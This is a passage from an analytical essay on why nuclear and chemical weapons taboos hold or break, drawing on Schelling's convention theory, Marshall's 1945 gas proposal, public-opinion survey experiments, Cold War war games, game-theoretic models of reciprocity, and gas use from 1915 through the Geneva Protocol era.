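If Paul is right, a leader should be more willing to use the bomb when nobody would find out, or when other governments would excuse it. A leader who had internalized a taboo would refuse even then. Restraint should also be strongest in the states that care most about stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, which does not follow from the taboo account. Nixon and Eisenhower fit Paul's account well, and McNamara fits Tannenwald's. If the public is as ready to approve nuclear use as *Atomic Aversion* reports, the opinion that restrained Eisenhower and Nixon may be less dependable now.

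The economist Thomas Schelling explained the non-use of nuclear weapons in terms of expectations. *An Astonishing Sixty Years* (Schelling 2005) says that the most spectacular event of the past half century was one that did not occur. Schelling saw the line between nuclear and other weapons as a convention, much like an agreement that nobody had to sign. Enemies who want to keep a war limited need a limit that both can recognize. "No nuclear weapons" is such a limit, but under "only small ones" they could argue about what counts as small. By the end of the 1950s, engineers could make nuclear weapons less powerful than the largest conventional bombs, but size was "no excuse from the curse", as Schelling says in a passage reproduced in Krepon's *Tom Schelling, Mini-Nukes and the Nuclear Taboo*.

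This explanation accounts for Cohen's failure at the State Department at least as well as a moral taboo does. The planners told him that their objection was political, and the designs had little left in them to horrify anyone.

Schelling's account treats nuclear restraint as a convention, so it predicts restraint even between leaders with no moral objection, provided that each expects the other to observe the line. Dulles thought the distinction between nuclear and ordinary weapons was false, but he still had to respect it because everybody else drew it. The account also predicts that the restraint would be brittle. Paul reports Schelling's view that nobody could contain nuclear weapons once they had entered combat. If the line consists of a shared expectation, a single use could destroy it, even if other states protested. If the line is a moral taboo, protest might repair the damage. The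 norm against gas has survived several violations, which supports the moral explanation in that case, but there is no comparable evidence for nuclear weapons because the norm against their use has not been violated.

### Marshall's proposal to use gas

One of Price and Tannenwald's best examples of restraint is that American forces did not gas the Japanese soldiers dug into caves on the Pacific islands. But in late May 1945, General George Marshall, the head of the US Army, suggested using gas to Secretary of War Henry Stimson. Thousands of Americans had died on Okinawa, and an invasion of Japan's main islands was due to follow. Marshall wanted to use gas against the last pockets of resistance, away from civilians. He argued that it was no less humane than phosphorus or flamethrowers. Germany had made a similar argument in 1915.

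Marshall's reasons may have been moral too. Someone who would refuse to break a taboo for money or convenience might still consider breaking it to save something equally sacred, and Marshall had the lives of American soldiers to weigh against the rule. If so, a weapons taboo can fail to restrain even people who take it seriously when it conflicts with another sacred value.

This is a problem for anyone relying on a taboo, because such a conflict is most likely to arise in war when the forbidden weapon would be most useful. It may also explain why Eisenhower's advisers could plan for gas and atomic weapons together during a costly stalemate, though none of them was ready to use either casually.

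Some of the obstacles to using gas had weakened by then. Price notes that President Roosevelt, a firm opponent of gas, had died in April, and that racist propaganda had made gassing the Japanese more acceptable to much of the American public. But Admiral William Leahy, the president's chief of staff, stood in Marshall's way. In June, Leahy pointed out that Roosevelt had publicly promised in 1943 that the United States would not use gas unless its enemies used it first. The proposal went no further, and Japan surrendered in August, before the invasion.

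So the rule held because a senior official insisted on keeping a dead president's promise and because the war ended when it did. Marshall, at least, had not found gas unthinkable. Even so, the stigma made a difference. In the same months, Marshall also looked briefly into using atomic bombs on the battlefield to support the invasion, which no promise or treaty prohibited. American officials dropped two atomic bombs on cities but left their gas unused, a difference that destructiveness alone cannot explain.

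## What do surveys and war games reveal about the strength of weapons taboos?

The American archives record what a small number of officials said in the few wars where they considered using gas or nuclear weapons. In a survey experiment, researchers can describe the same hypothetical war to thousands of people and change one detail at a time, such as the weapon or the expected death toll. Each version goes to a randomly chosen group, so any difference between the groups' answers comes from that detail or from chance. The method's weakness is that respondents don't face the consequences of their choices.

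### A terrorist laboratory and a war with Iran

In *Atomic Aversion*, Press, Sagan and Valentino asked Americans to imagine that al-Qaeda was building a nuclear bomb in a laboratory in Syria. American commanders could attack the laboratory with conventional or nuclear missiles, and either would kill about the same number of civilians. The researchers varied the odds of success. When both kinds of missile had a 90 percent chance, about a fifth of respondents preferred the nuclear strike. When the conventional missiles' chance fell to 45 percent, about half did.

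In July 2015 Sagan and Valentino gave a representative sample of Americans a choice modeled on the one Truman faced in 1945. Respondents read a news story in which Iran attacks an American warship and Congress declares war. By the time the president must decide, the fighting has killed more than 10,000 American troops, according to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*. The president can continue with an invasion that will kill about 20,000 more, or drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city to try to end the war.

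The two researchers published the results in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017) and restate them in *Does the Noncombatant Immunity Norm Have Stopping Power?* When the bomb would kill an estimated 100,000 civilians, 56 percent preferred it to the invasion. Stanford News' *Public opinion unlikely to curb a U.S. president's use of nuclear weapons* (2017) reports that 60 percent would approve of a strike that killed 2 million. Approving of a strike is easier than preferring it, because people may support a president whose choice they would not have made themselves.

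A separate group read about a conventional raid that would also kill 100,000 civilians, and 67 percent preferred it to the invasion. That is 11 points more than supported the nuclear strike, a gap that roughly measures how much the word "nuclear" mattered when the death toll was the same. Most respondents accepted deliberately killing a city's civilians with either weapon, so the experiment casts at least as much doubt on the strength of the rule against attacking civilians as on that of the nuclear taboo. Sagan and Valentino conclude that it undermines both. They also found that a large majority of those who favored the bomb held the Iranian people partly responsible for not having overthrown their government.

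In *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, Slovic, Peterson and colleagues (2026) reran the Iran scenario with 2,957 American adults in the autumn of 2024. They varied the number of troops the United States would lose in the ground war from 100 to 40,000. In one version, they gave no number and described only political tension and opposition to the war at home. The bomb would kill either 100,000 or 2 million Iranians and, in nearly every version, prevent any further American losses.

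Support for the smaller strike rose from 13.8 percent when the story gave no troop losses to 50 percent when it gave losses of 40,000. For the larger strike, it rose from 14.8 to 35.9 percent. A loss of only 100 soldiers was enough to persuade more than a fifth of respondents. This is hard to reconcile with a taboo in the strict sense, because people who hardly consider breaking a rule shouldn't care whether 1,000 or 40,000 soldiers are at stake.

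How the story presented the losses also mattered. More people supported a bomb that cut losses from 8,000 to zero than one that cut them from 20,000 to 12,000, although both would save 8,000 soldiers. Some people who had rejected a bomb that would kill 2 million were willing to use one that would kill 100,000 once they saw the two side by side.

Support for a nuclear strike varied greatly with temperament. Slovic and colleagues asked eight questions about domestic matters such as the death penalty and abortion. People who gave the punitive answer to at least five were almost five times as likely to back a strike as people who gave it to one or none. Republicans were about twice as supportive as Democrats overall, but most of that gap disappeared among people who were equally punitive.

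Support was nevertheless lower than in 2015, when 56 percent chose the bomb to save 20,000 soldiers. The drop may not mean the norm is recovering, because the 2024 respondents were paid volunteers from an online platform and unusually well educated, so the two figures are not really comparable.

### Are people more averse to gas than to nuclear weapons?

If a taboo simply reflected how much damage a weapon does, people should object more to nuclear weapons than to chemical ones. Researchers tested this in the spring of 2021 on 2,350 Americans and Britons. Respondents read a story in which North Korea had invaded the South, and an American and British coalition was fighting its way into the North with heavy losses. Air strikes had already destroyed North Korea's ability to use nuclear or chemical weapons, so respondents had little reason to fear retaliation with either. The coalition's commander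 then proposed an air attack to force a surrender. One group read about conventional bombing, another about nuclear strikes and a third about chemical strikes.

Of the 2,138 people who passed checks that they had read the story, 43 percent approved of the conventional bombing, 21 percent of the nuclear strikes and 14 percent of the chemical strikes. Fewer people approved of the chemical strikes even though they expected the nuclear strikes to kill more civilians. Varying the stated death toll between about 25,000 and 160,000 did not significantly change approval.

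A follow-up survey of 596 people suggests a reason. Most thought nuclear and chemical weapons equally immoral, but 60 percent associated nuclear weapons more with modern, powerful countries, and only 6 percent said that of chemical weapons. A majority connected chemical weapons with terrorists. This fits Price's history, in which giving up gas became a mark of a civilized state. But the United States and Britain have scrapped their chemical weapons and kept their nuclear ones, so respondents may just have been approving of what their own side has. A survey in a country with neither weapon would be a better test.

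The best evidence on how people fighting a real war view gas is a 1944 survey of a representative sample of enlisted American soldiers in Hawaii. Blair and Horowitz (2024) analyzed the declassified survey in *Military Attitudes on the Chemical Weapons Taboo*. The soldiers were in a total war against an enemy that had used chemical weapons. Twenty-four percent wanted the United States to use gas first, and another 67 percent wanted to use it only in retaliation.

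Although 91 percent favored using gas in some circumstances, 67 percent wanted to use it only if Japan did so first, which was what Roosevelt had promised in 1943. Only 24 percent wanted to break that promise, as General Marshall proposed a year later. We can't tell from these figures why the majority wanted to wait for Japan to go first. Some may have thought that starting a gas war was wrong, and others may have been afraid of being gassed.

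Soldiers in the sample who had breathed tear gas in a training exercise that the armed forces still use were less willing to use chemical weapons. Blair and Horowitz conclude that a visceral experience can strengthen a taboo even in a war that encourages people to abandon it. But the exercise may also have taught soldiers what they would suffer if Japan retaliated in kind, so self-interest could explain some of their reluctance.

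### How officials behaved in war games

Neither enlisted men nor the public decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Between 1958 and 1972, senior American officials and officers played out invented crises in political-military war games, then discussed why they had acted as they did. *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (Pauly 2018) examines the records of 26 of these games, some against nuclear-armed opponents and some against non-nuclear ones, to find out why the players were reluctant to use nuclear weapons.

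Ludvik (2019), in *Article Review 120*, counts twelve war games in which players mentioned the fear of retaliation. Players doubted that nuclear weapons were necessary or would work in nine games, and worried about their country's reputation in eight. Moral objections came up in only three games (Ludvik elsewhere says two) and the danger of setting a precedent in one. Ludvik concludes that few policymakers can have held a moral taboo.

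The players discussed retaliation and effectiveness, which they would have had no need to do if they found nuclear use unthinkable. That weakens the argument that they didn't discuss the taboo because they took it for granted. Their worry about reputation is better evidence of a norm. Using the bomb could damage America's reputation only if other people condemned it, so these players seem to have believed that others held the norm, whatever they thought themselves. Paul's idea of a tradition fits that better than a taboo does.

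The counts are also less reliable than they look. Ludvik finds about a quarter of Pauly's coding decisions debatable. In one game, DETEX, the designers tried to make small nuclear weapons as attractive and safe to use as possible, but the players still couldn't see how nuclear bombing would deter further attack. Pauly classed their reason as ambiguous, while Ludvik thinks it was plausibly doubt about the weapons' usefulness. Pauly describes another game only as a "Poland crisis". If it resembled the Soviet invasion of Hungary in 1956, when NATO did not intervene, it would be unsurprising that the players didn't use nuclear weapons.

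Players gave fear of retaliation as their only reason for not using nuclear weapons in five games, and impracticality as their only reason in one. They always cited reputation, ethics and precedent alongside some other reason, so the records cannot show that any of these three alone would have stopped a nuclear strike.

The officials were much more cautious than undergraduates who played similar games at Stanford in the 1960s, so a survey of the public may be a poor guide to how a president would behave. The games are also unrealistic in their own ways, although John McNaughton, a Pentagon official who had played in some that Schelling designed, remarked during the Cuban missile crisis on how realistic they had been.

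### A myth, or stronger than ever?

Schwartz (2024), in *The Nuclear Taboo Is a Myth*, argues that surveys refute the existence of a nuclear taboo. Schwartz uses "taboo" in its strict sense, and the surveys offer little evidence of a taboo that strong. Experiments in the United States, China, Britain, France and Israel have found majorities or near-majorities willing to support their own government's use of nuclear weapons when it would save their soldiers' lives or work better than the alternative.

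Schwartz's experiments in the United States and India tested whether people would condemn a nuclear attack by another country. The scenarios included a war with Iran and a terrorist group's buried weapons laboratory, and Schwartz varied which country used nuclear weapons. Between 37 and 54 percent supported nuclear use by a foreign country. Respondents judged allies and partners no more harshly than their own government, but judged other foreign countries more harshly.

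Schwartz concedes that none of the targets had nuclear weapons and that the stories emphasized the benefits of a strike. Since many people still refused, Schwartz accepts that a weaker norm exists among part of the public. The "myth" is therefore only the strictest form of the taboo, which the American war plans of 1953 had already given reason to doubt.

The political scientist Charli Carpenter, who directs the Human Security Lab at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, makes the opposite claim. In *Why the Nuclear Taboo Is Stronger Than Ever* (2025), as quoted on the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money, Carpenter reports that 83 percent of Americans consider nuclear use a violation of international law, a share that has held steady since 2017. Carpenter gives most weight to people with military training, who might have to carry out an order to use nuclear weapons.

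UMass Amherst's *As Iran Crisis Unfolded, Military-Trained Americans' Support of President's Sole Authority* gives the results of a survey of 750 American troops and veterans in June 2025, while Israel and then the United States were bombing Iranian nuclear sites. When asked about an order to help drop a nuclear bomb on a city, 44 percent said they would comply and 42 percent said they would refuse. Most of the rest wrote their own answers, including one who said they would "become violently ill". In *US public opinion could tie Trump's hands in war with Iran* (2025), Carpenter notes that the share who would comply had fallen five percentage points in a year.

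These figures are better evidence that the norm has held than that it has strengthened. Both surveys have margins of error of around four points, so sampling alone could produce a five-point fall. The 83 percent figure held steady, and the share who say nuclear weapons should never be used was 21 percent in both years. Bombing a city's population is unlawful with any weapon, so some of those who would refuse may be following the law on civilians rather than a nuclear taboo.

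Carpenter's most striking sign of change is that the share of respondents who would allow nuclear use only in "extreme and limited circumstances" rose from 48 to 61 percent during the crisis. These figures are hard to reconcile with the university's figure of 47 percent for the whole survey. The rise might also reflect distrust of the president in office more than a change in attitudes toward nuclear weapons.

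Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers ask the question. OpenGlobalRights' *Americans to Trump* describes how Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery repeated the Iran experiment with 2,500 Americans. One group had to choose between the strike and the ground war, as before. Others could say what they thought of the two options, or first read legal or ethical arguments about killing civilians. Support for the strike dropped sharply with these changes.

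A forced choice counts people as supporters of a strike even if they would have preferred to reject both options. But a president in such a war would also have to choose, and would hear from generals about the soldiers and from lawyers about the civilians. An estimate of 20,000 American deaths raises respondents' support for a strike, while a reminder of the Geneva Conventions lowers it. Approval for a nuclear strike was 60 percent in the Iran experiment and 21 percent in the Korean one, so neither number should be taken as the strength of the norm.

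It is unclear whether a real war would raise or lower the support for nuclear strikes that surveys find. Gelpi and Assaf (2020) object that invented scenarios lack real political stakes, and they built an experiment around Donald Trump's statements on nuclear weapons before the 2016 election. Sagan and Valentino accept that a thought experiment cannot recreate the emotions of 1945, but they expect those emotions to make people more willing to use the bomb, which would mean their figures are too low. By contrast, Schwartz notes that vivid information about what a nuclear strike does to people reduces support. Photographs of the victims might therefore turn the public against a strike it had favored.

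Public attitudes restrain leaders only if leaders pay attention to them. Sagan and Valentino think the public is unlikely to hold back a president who wants to use nuclear weapons in a desperate war. Yet Eisenhower and Dulles did heed the outrage they expected, though they had no experiments to check whether they were right. Schwartz argues that foreigners are not especially hostile to nuclear use, and traces the belief that they would be to NSC 68, an influential American policy paper of 1950. If so, some past restraint rested on a misjudgment of public opinion, and a president who had read the surveys would have less reason to hold back.

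## Do prohibitions hold because each side fears the other's reply?

Players in the American war games brought up retaliation far more often than moral objections. A ban might therefore last because breaking it is dangerous, whatever anyone thinks of the weapon. A commander can fear the retaliatory strike itself, or fear that the enemy will stop holding back for the rest of the war.

### Retaliation and reciprocity

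Retaliation in kind, meaning answering with the same forbidden weapon, deters by threatening immediate harm. It can work between governments that share no rule and expect to meet only once, provided the victim will still have the weapon and the will to use it after the first attack. Reciprocity means keeping a rule as long as the other side does. It depends on a continuing relationship, because a violator loses the other side's future restraint.

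In *The Persistence of Reciprocity in International Humanitarian Law*, Peeler distinguishes the reciprocity that states write into treaties from the reciprocity they practice as policy, whatever the law requires. The Geneva Protocol is an example of the first, because most states that joined it reserved the right to stop observing it toward any state that broke it.

A policy of reciprocity can also lead a state to treat its enemies generously. In Vietnam the United States worried about Americans in enemy hands, so it treated captured Viet Cong fighters as prisoners of war even though the Viet Cong did not keep the Geneva Conventions. After 2001 it refused that status to Taliban and al-Qaeda detainees. Peeler thinks the same calculation explains both decisions, since the Taliban and al-Qaeda had far less power to retaliate against captured Americans.

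A state can also retaliate with something other than the forbidden weapon, though this may not deter anyone. The political scientist James Morrow gives an example in a draft book chapter that the IILJ, a New York University law institute, circulated with its *Hauser Globalization Colloquium Fall 2009* (2009). A Japanese law of 1942 threatened captured American airmen with death or long imprisonment for bombing Japan. A Japanese colonel later testified that the aim was to frighten American mothers into starting an anti-war movement, but the raids continued. On August 15, 1945, when executions could no longer deter raids because the emperor had announced the surrender, the colonel's group heard the announcement and then beheaded seventeen airmen outside Fukuoka.

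### When does restraint pay?

Game theorists model reciprocity with the prisoner's dilemma. In each round, say each month, two states at war decide whether to keep or break a ban. If both keep it, each gets a payoff R, and if both break it, each gets a lower payoff P. A state that breaks it alone gets the best payoff, T, and its victim gets the worst.

In a single round, each state does better by breaking the ban, whatever the other does. Both therefore break it, although both would have been better off if both had complied.

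Repetition can change this. Suppose each state keeps the ban until the other breaks it, then breaks it in every later round. A government values a payoff in the next round at δ times the same payoff now, where δ is between 0 and 1. This weight is low if the government is impatient or expects the war to end soon.

A state that always keeps the ban gets:

R + δR + δ²R + … = R / (1 − δ)

A state that breaks it now gets T once and P ever after:

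T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP / (1 − δ)

Keeping the ban is at least as good when R / (1 − δ) ≥ T + δP / (1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives R ≥ T − δ(T − P), and so:

**δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)**

The numerator is the immediate gain from cheating, and the denominator is that gain plus R − P, the loss in each later round.

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the weight on the future, δ, must be at least 2/4, or 0.5. If cheating yields 20 instead of 5, δ must be at least 17/19, or about 0.89. If δ is just the chance that the war lasts another round, the two sides must expect a war of at least two rounds in the first case and nine and a half in the second. The more a surprise attack with the weapon would gain, the longer the war each side must expect for restraint to hold. A weapon that could win the war outright is the hardest to restrain this way, because victory would also remove the enemy's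 chance to punish the breach.

The condition assumes that punishment starts in the next round, but a victim that doesn't have the weapon may need time to build it. If that takes k rounds, the cheater collects T in each of them, and δ^k, rather than δ, has to reach the threshold. A delay of five rounds raises the required δ from 0.5 to about 0.87 with the first set of payoffs, and to about 0.98 with the second.

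Even a government that cares a lot about the future may break the ban. If each side expects the other to violate it in every round, neither gains by holding back alone, so mutual violation is also a stable outcome. The formula shows when restraint is possible, but each side must also expect it from the other.

### Treaties as shared expectations

In Morrow's theory, the purpose of a treaty is to set out which acts are forbidden and what will follow if somebody commits them. Ratification shows publicly who has accepted these terms. Morrow calls the result a "common conjecture", a shared belief about how everyone will behave. A rule fails if a state openly rejects it, or if a state accepts it but gains more by breaking it.

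Morrow thinks both sides are partly right in the old argument over whether self-interest or norms explain how states behave. Self-interest rules out most patterns of behavior, because some state would gain by departing from them. Several patterns usually remain, and shared understandings determine which one states follow.

Morrow (2009), in *Modeling Minutia*, first models soldiers on a battlefield, who each meet an enemy and either honor the rule or violate it. Soldiers differ in how much they dislike committing violations, but all of them suffer if they hold back while the enemy does not. Suppose that a soldier loses 1 when both sides violate and 1.1 when he holds back against a violator, and that the temptation to violate is worth 0.1. Morrow's formulas then allow three stable outcomes, in which about 11 percent, about 89 percent, or all of the soldiers violate the rule. These rates differ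 only because the soldiers expect different behavior from the enemy, since their weapons and characters are the same in all three cases.

Gas may be slightly different. Morrow suggests that a soldier might prefer a small risk of being gassed to the certainty of a battlefield where both sides use gas regularly. If so, even a soldier who expects some violations does better by holding back, which makes restraint easier to sustain.

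Reciprocity between governments has a further problem, which Morrow calls noise. A government cannot always tell what the other side has done or who decided it. Frightened or vengeful soldiers shoot prisoners even when their commanders forbid it. The enemy knows that prisoners were killed but not what the orders were, so it may retaliate against a government that was trying to keep the rule. But if the enemy ignores such incidents, a government could order killings and pass them off as the acts of undisciplined soldiers.

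Clear rules reduce this problem because both sides can recognize a breach. Military discipline reduces it too, but in Morrow's model a government polices its soldiers only when this is fairly easy. Gas should be among the easiest weapons to police, since soldiers can't use it until somebody has made it, shipped it to the front and issued it. The enemy can therefore learn a good deal from a large gas attack about the government behind it.

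### What the compliance record shows

Morrow and Hyeran Jo built a dataset of twentieth-century wars between states to test the theory. Each pair of enemies appears twice, once for each state's conduct toward the other. The dataset covers nine issues: aerial bombing, armistices, chemical and biological weapons, civilians, cultural property, declarations of war, conduct at sea, prisoners and the wounded.

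In *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007), Morrow finds that compliance is lower on issues where individuals have more scope to commit violations. States complied best on chemical and biological weapons, where individuals have little scope, and poorly on the treatment of civilians, whom almost any soldier can rob or kill.

When both enemies had ratified the relevant treaty, reciprocity was stronger, meaning that each side's conduct depended more on the other's. This helps sustain a rule while both sides keep it, but it also makes a breach by one side more likely to lead to a breach by the other. Democracies that had ratified a treaty were more likely to comply with it, whereas ratification made no difference to other governments' behavior. In a book draft, Morrow adds that legal obligation had little effect on its own and mattered mainly by restraining some states that would otherwise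 have been unrestrained and by clarifying what counted as a violation.

These patterns fit the theory, but enemies can behave alike for reasons other than reciprocity. Two governments that are both fighting for survival, or that have both taught their soldiers to despise the enemy, may treat prisoners equally badly without reacting to each other. Morrow considers cultural explanations for the treatment of prisoners in the two world wars and rejects them in favor of reciprocity.

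The high score for chemical weapons is a poor measure of restraint, because many states in the wars it covers had no gas to use. Allison and Herzog (2019), in *Gas, Norms, and Statistics*, break down the 222 entries on chemical and biological weapons. Morrow and Jo found no violations in 173 of them, minor ones in 3, some major ones in 9 and many in 20, and lacked the evidence to judge the other 17.

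### Gas in 1915

The First World War suggests that the ability to retaliate is not enough to uphold a prohibition. According to NDU Press (2020), the major European powers had all ratified the 1899 declaration against gas shells and a broader ban on poison and poisoned weapons. Germany's enemies in the west were industrial states that could learn to make gas, but German troops still released chlorine on French and Algerian soldiers at Ypres, Belgium, on April 22, 1915.

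Britain answered with chlorine at Loos in September. Both sides then added phosgene and mustard gas and kept using them until the war ended. The Arms Control Association (2021) attributes about 90,000 casualties to gas, but historians usually give that figure for deaths alone.

German commanders had some warning that this would happen. Crown Prince Rupprecht of Bavaria, who led an army on the Western Front, wrote in his diary that the enemy would copy the weapon and could use it far more often than Germany, because the wind usually blew from the west. But Germany had the world's leading chemical industry, and the high command expected its enemies to need a long time to catch up, which in fact took them five months. As the formula shows, such a delay can make cheating attractive even to a government that cares about the future.

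Germany gained little from the delay. The high command treated Ypres largely as a trial and had few reserves ready to push through the gap that the gas opened. It gave up the enemy's restraint for a small advance, which suggests that it hadn't thought very carefully about how the enemy would later retaliate.

The common conjecture was also weak. The 1899 declaration covered only projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread gas, and the Germans released theirs from cylinders. By its own terms, it would also stop binding anyone once a state outside it joined the war. French troops had fired tear-gas cartridges in 1914, and the Germans had tried irritant shells, so each side could say that the other had started it. The ban on poison left less room for excuses. According to NDU Press, hardly anyone disputed that the gas was poison, although people argued about whether a cloud drifting into a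 trench counted as "treacherous" killing, which the same rules forbade.

Germany broke a fairly clear rule even though its enemies could retaliate. This doesn't refute the reciprocity account, because the German command did not expect them to retaliate quickly. It shows that the threat of retaliation works only if the attacker believes it, and in 1915 nobody had yet seen a gas war between industrial states.

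### Gas in Europe, 1939 to 1945

When war broke out in 1939, Britain and France declared that they would observe the Geneva Protocol if Germany did, and Germany gave a matching assurance. In May 1942 Winston Churchill, the British prime minister, extended the threat to protect an ally, warning that Britain would use gas on German cities if Germany used it on the Soviet Union.

British restraint depended on circumstances, as the theory predicts. In the summer of 1940, when a German invasion seemed likely, British commanders planned to use gas on troops landing on the beaches, even if Germany had not used it first. The theory predicts this because a government that may not survive the next month has little reason to preserve mutual restraint whose benefits would come over years.

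Churchill considered using gas again in July 1944, when German flying bombs were killing people in London. He asked the chiefs of staff to study "in cold blood" whether to use it against Germany, and said he would want it only if it were a matter of life or death or would shorten the war by a year. He dismissed the moral objection as absurd, since everybody had used gas in the previous war.

The military planners advised against using gas first. They thought Germany would reply with gas, which would put the Allied armies at a disadvantage in France and expose British cities to attack. They also warned that the Allies' relations with French civilians would suffer once it became known that the Allies had started it. Churchill was not convinced, but complained that he could not fight the parsons and the warriors at the same time.

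This is unusually good evidence for the fear of retaliation, because Churchill had no moral scruple that could explain the restraint instead. His conditions also match the formula, since they describe a very large gain from cheating or a very short future. Still, the planners' worry about French opinion and Churchill's remark about parsons suggest that the stigma made a weak military case harder to push through.

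Germany had its own reasons to hold back. Its chemists had discovered nerve agents far deadlier than anything the Allies had, and its factories made thousands of tons of one, tabun. But in 1943 Otto Ambros, an expert from the chemical company IG Farben, told Hitler that the Allies could probably make nerve agents too. The Allies had none, but fear of them helped deter German leaders, whose predecessors in 1915 had made the opposite mistake of underestimating the Allies' ability to reply with gas.

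Allied bombers gave Germany a more solid reason not to use gas. Allison and Herzog cite the commander of the German chemical troops, who wrote in 1949 about why Germany had not used it on the Normandy beaches. He said Allied air superiority had become so great that starting a gas war might have had incalculable consequences at home, "quite apart from the moral and political aspects". The general was writing for the US Army and had an interest in mentioning morality. The regime he served had murdered vast numbers of people with gas in its extermination camps, so it is hard to believe that horror of gas restrained its leaders on the battlefield.

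Price and Tannenwald contrast the restraint on gas with the firebombing of cities, which fear of retaliation did not prevent. Accidents mistaken for deliberate attacks may explain the difference. On the night of August 24, 1940, German aircraft bombed central London, apparently by mistake. Churchill took it as deliberate and sent bombers to Berlin the next night, and within two weeks Germany was attacking London on purpose. Bombers at that time often missed by miles, so neither side could tell a stray bomb from a change of policy. It was much easier to see whether a side had used any gas at all.

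Accidents could also happen with gas. In December 1943 a German air raid on the Italian port of Bari hit an American ship carrying mustard bombs. The United States had sent them so that it could retaliate if Germany used gas first. The mustard killed more than eighty Allied servicemen and an unknown number of civilians. The Allies kept the cause secret, partly because Germany might have concluded that they were about to start a gas war. Restraint survived partly by luck, because the gas that escaped was the Allies' own.

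Reciprocity explains the last months of the war less well. By the spring of 1945 Hitler had almost no future to protect, and some of his associates urged him to use nerve agents. Concern for German civilians also seems an unlikely reason for his restraint, since in March he ordered the destruction of the factories and bridges they would need to survive. Under the simple condition for restraint, Germany should have broken the ban.

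Morrow's model of war between states offers a possible answer. In the model, two sides fight a series of battles, and violations raise both the chance of winning the next battle and the losses from fighting. Morrow finds that violations become more attractive as a side gets closer to victory, because winning a battle is then worth more. A side that is losing badly gains little from winning one more. This would explain why Churchill in 1944 and General Marshall in 1945 were tempted to use gas when their countries were winning, but it doesn't fit Britain's plans to use gas in 1940, when Britain was in danger. Germany may also have been unable to wage a gas war by 1945, because its factories and railways were collapsing.

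Reciprocity and the fear of retaliation explain much of the restraint in Europe, at least until the final months of the war. They don't explain the armies' lack of preparation for gas warfare, which Jeffrey Legro attributes to their own habits.

### Norms or deterrence?

Damir Kovačević, Afrimadona and Martin Claar looked beyond the European case, using Morrow and Jo's data to test the two explanations on interstate wars across the century. They tracked how each state that had chemical weapons acted toward each enemy, year by year, and concluded that norms explained non-use better than deterrence did. Norms are difficult to quantify, however, and they described their own measures of norm strength as experimental.

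Allison and Herzog found a more basic problem. The three scholars had reported 222 cases of chemical weapons use, but 222 is the number of entries in the dataset, and most entries record no violation. Only 29 met the scholars' own threshold for a confirmed violation. Six of those 29 either involved something other than chemical weapons, such as expanding bullets or germ weapons, or rested on a claim that the cited historian had denied.

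That leaves 23 entries from four wars: the First World War (18 entries), Italy's war in Ethiopia, Japan's war in China, and the war between Iran and Iraq. The entries are also not independent. Germany's use of gas against Britain and its use against France, for example, both followed from its decision to use gas on the Western Front, so they are hardly separate tests of a theory.

The data end in 1990, so they exclude the Gulf War, when Iraq had chemical weapons but did not use them against the American-led coalition. Allison and Herzog say deterrence played an important part in Iraq's restraint, as it did in British and German restraint in the Second World War. They also fault the three scholars for leaving out military usefulness. They doubt that new treaties caused the decline, because gas had almost disappeared from wars between states decades before the Chemical Weapons Convention took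 effect in 1997.

Their criticism shows that the statistical case for norms is weak, but not that deterrence explains the record better. Allison and Herzog themselves expect the reasons for non-use to differ from case to case and seldom to have a single cause. Both teams want detailed case studies alongside the statistics. Only four wars involved the use of gas, so a regression has very little data to draw on, however carefully researchers code it.

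Kovačević and colleagues also planned to extend their work to civil wars, where the norm looks much less secure. Carnegie Council's *The Rise and Fall and Rise of Chemical Weapons* finds that somebody has used chemical weapons in almost every decade since the First World War. Allison and Herzog's list of first uses, which runs to 2019, shows that attacks within states continued after attacks between states had nearly stopped. Most uses in the past eighty years were against civilians, who don't have gas masks or chemical weapons of their own.

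Similarly, in three of the four interstate wars, the first side to use gas (Italy, Japan and Iraq) attacked an enemy that had none to retaliate with. Only Germany, in 1915, used it first against enemies who could build up a serious response within months.

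## Why are prohibitions broken against enemies that cannot reply in kind?

Since 1918, almost every army that has used poison gas on a large scale, including those of Italy, Japan and Iraq, has used it on people who had none. We would expect this if fear of retaliation restrained armies, but two other explanations fit many of the same wars. Attackers often thought their victims too uncivilized to deserve the protection of the rules, and other governments seldom punished the attackers. The three explanations are hard to separate because the peoples without chemical industries were usually also the ones that powerful states colonized or ignored.

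### Rules with an exception for outsiders

In 1139 the Second Lateran Council, an assembly of the Catholic Church, forbade crossbowmen and archers to shoot Christians but left them free to shoot Muslims and pagans. The ban didn't stop Christians from shooting each other. Kings went on hiring crossbowmen, and Richard I of England died of a crossbow wound in 1199 while besieging a castle in France.

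Expanding bullets flatten when they hit a body and tear a wide wound. The British made them in the 1890s at Dum Dum, near Calcutta, for wars on the Indian frontier. At the Hague conference of 1899, the British delegate, Sir John Ardagh, argued that a wounded civilized soldier goes off to the ambulance, whereas a wounded "savage" keeps charging. The conference banned the bullets over British and American objections, but only for wars between states that accepted the ban. British troops had fired such bullets at the Sudanese in 1898. In 1899 the government decided against using them on the Boers, white settlers in South Africa, who could have fired them back. As late as 1914, the British manual of military law applied the rules of war only to conflicts between civilized nations.

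### What the Geneva Protocol left open

States that joined the Geneva Protocol of 1925 agreed to be bound "as between themselves". In *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, Zanders (2026) draws two consequences from this phrase. The Protocol works like a contract, so if one side in a war uses gas, the other may respond with gas. The Protocol also leaves a member free to use gas against a state that has not joined, a colony that nobody recognizes as a state, or rebels.

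Many governments joined the Geneva Protocol with reservations that limited their obligations. France declared in May 1926 that the Protocol bound it only toward other members, and not toward any enemy whose forces or allies broke the rule, according to the American nonprofit NTI. The reference site ProCon lists the same two reservations for Spain, Britain, South Africa and the Soviet Union. In effect, these governments had promised only not to use gas first against other members.

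All members of the Protocol formally had the same right to reply in kind, but only those with gas could use it to enforce the Protocol themselves. The rest had to hope that someone else would enforce it for them.

The delegates at Geneva knew about this inequality. The United States first proposed banning gas exports, but countries without a chemical industry objected that this would leave them defenseless against countries that had one. Italy's delegate, General de Marinis, warned that the gas-producing powers would gain a disproportionate advantage unless everyone also gave up using gas. The conference dropped the export ban and prohibited use instead. Ten years later, Italy used gas against Ethiopia, which had no chemical industry.

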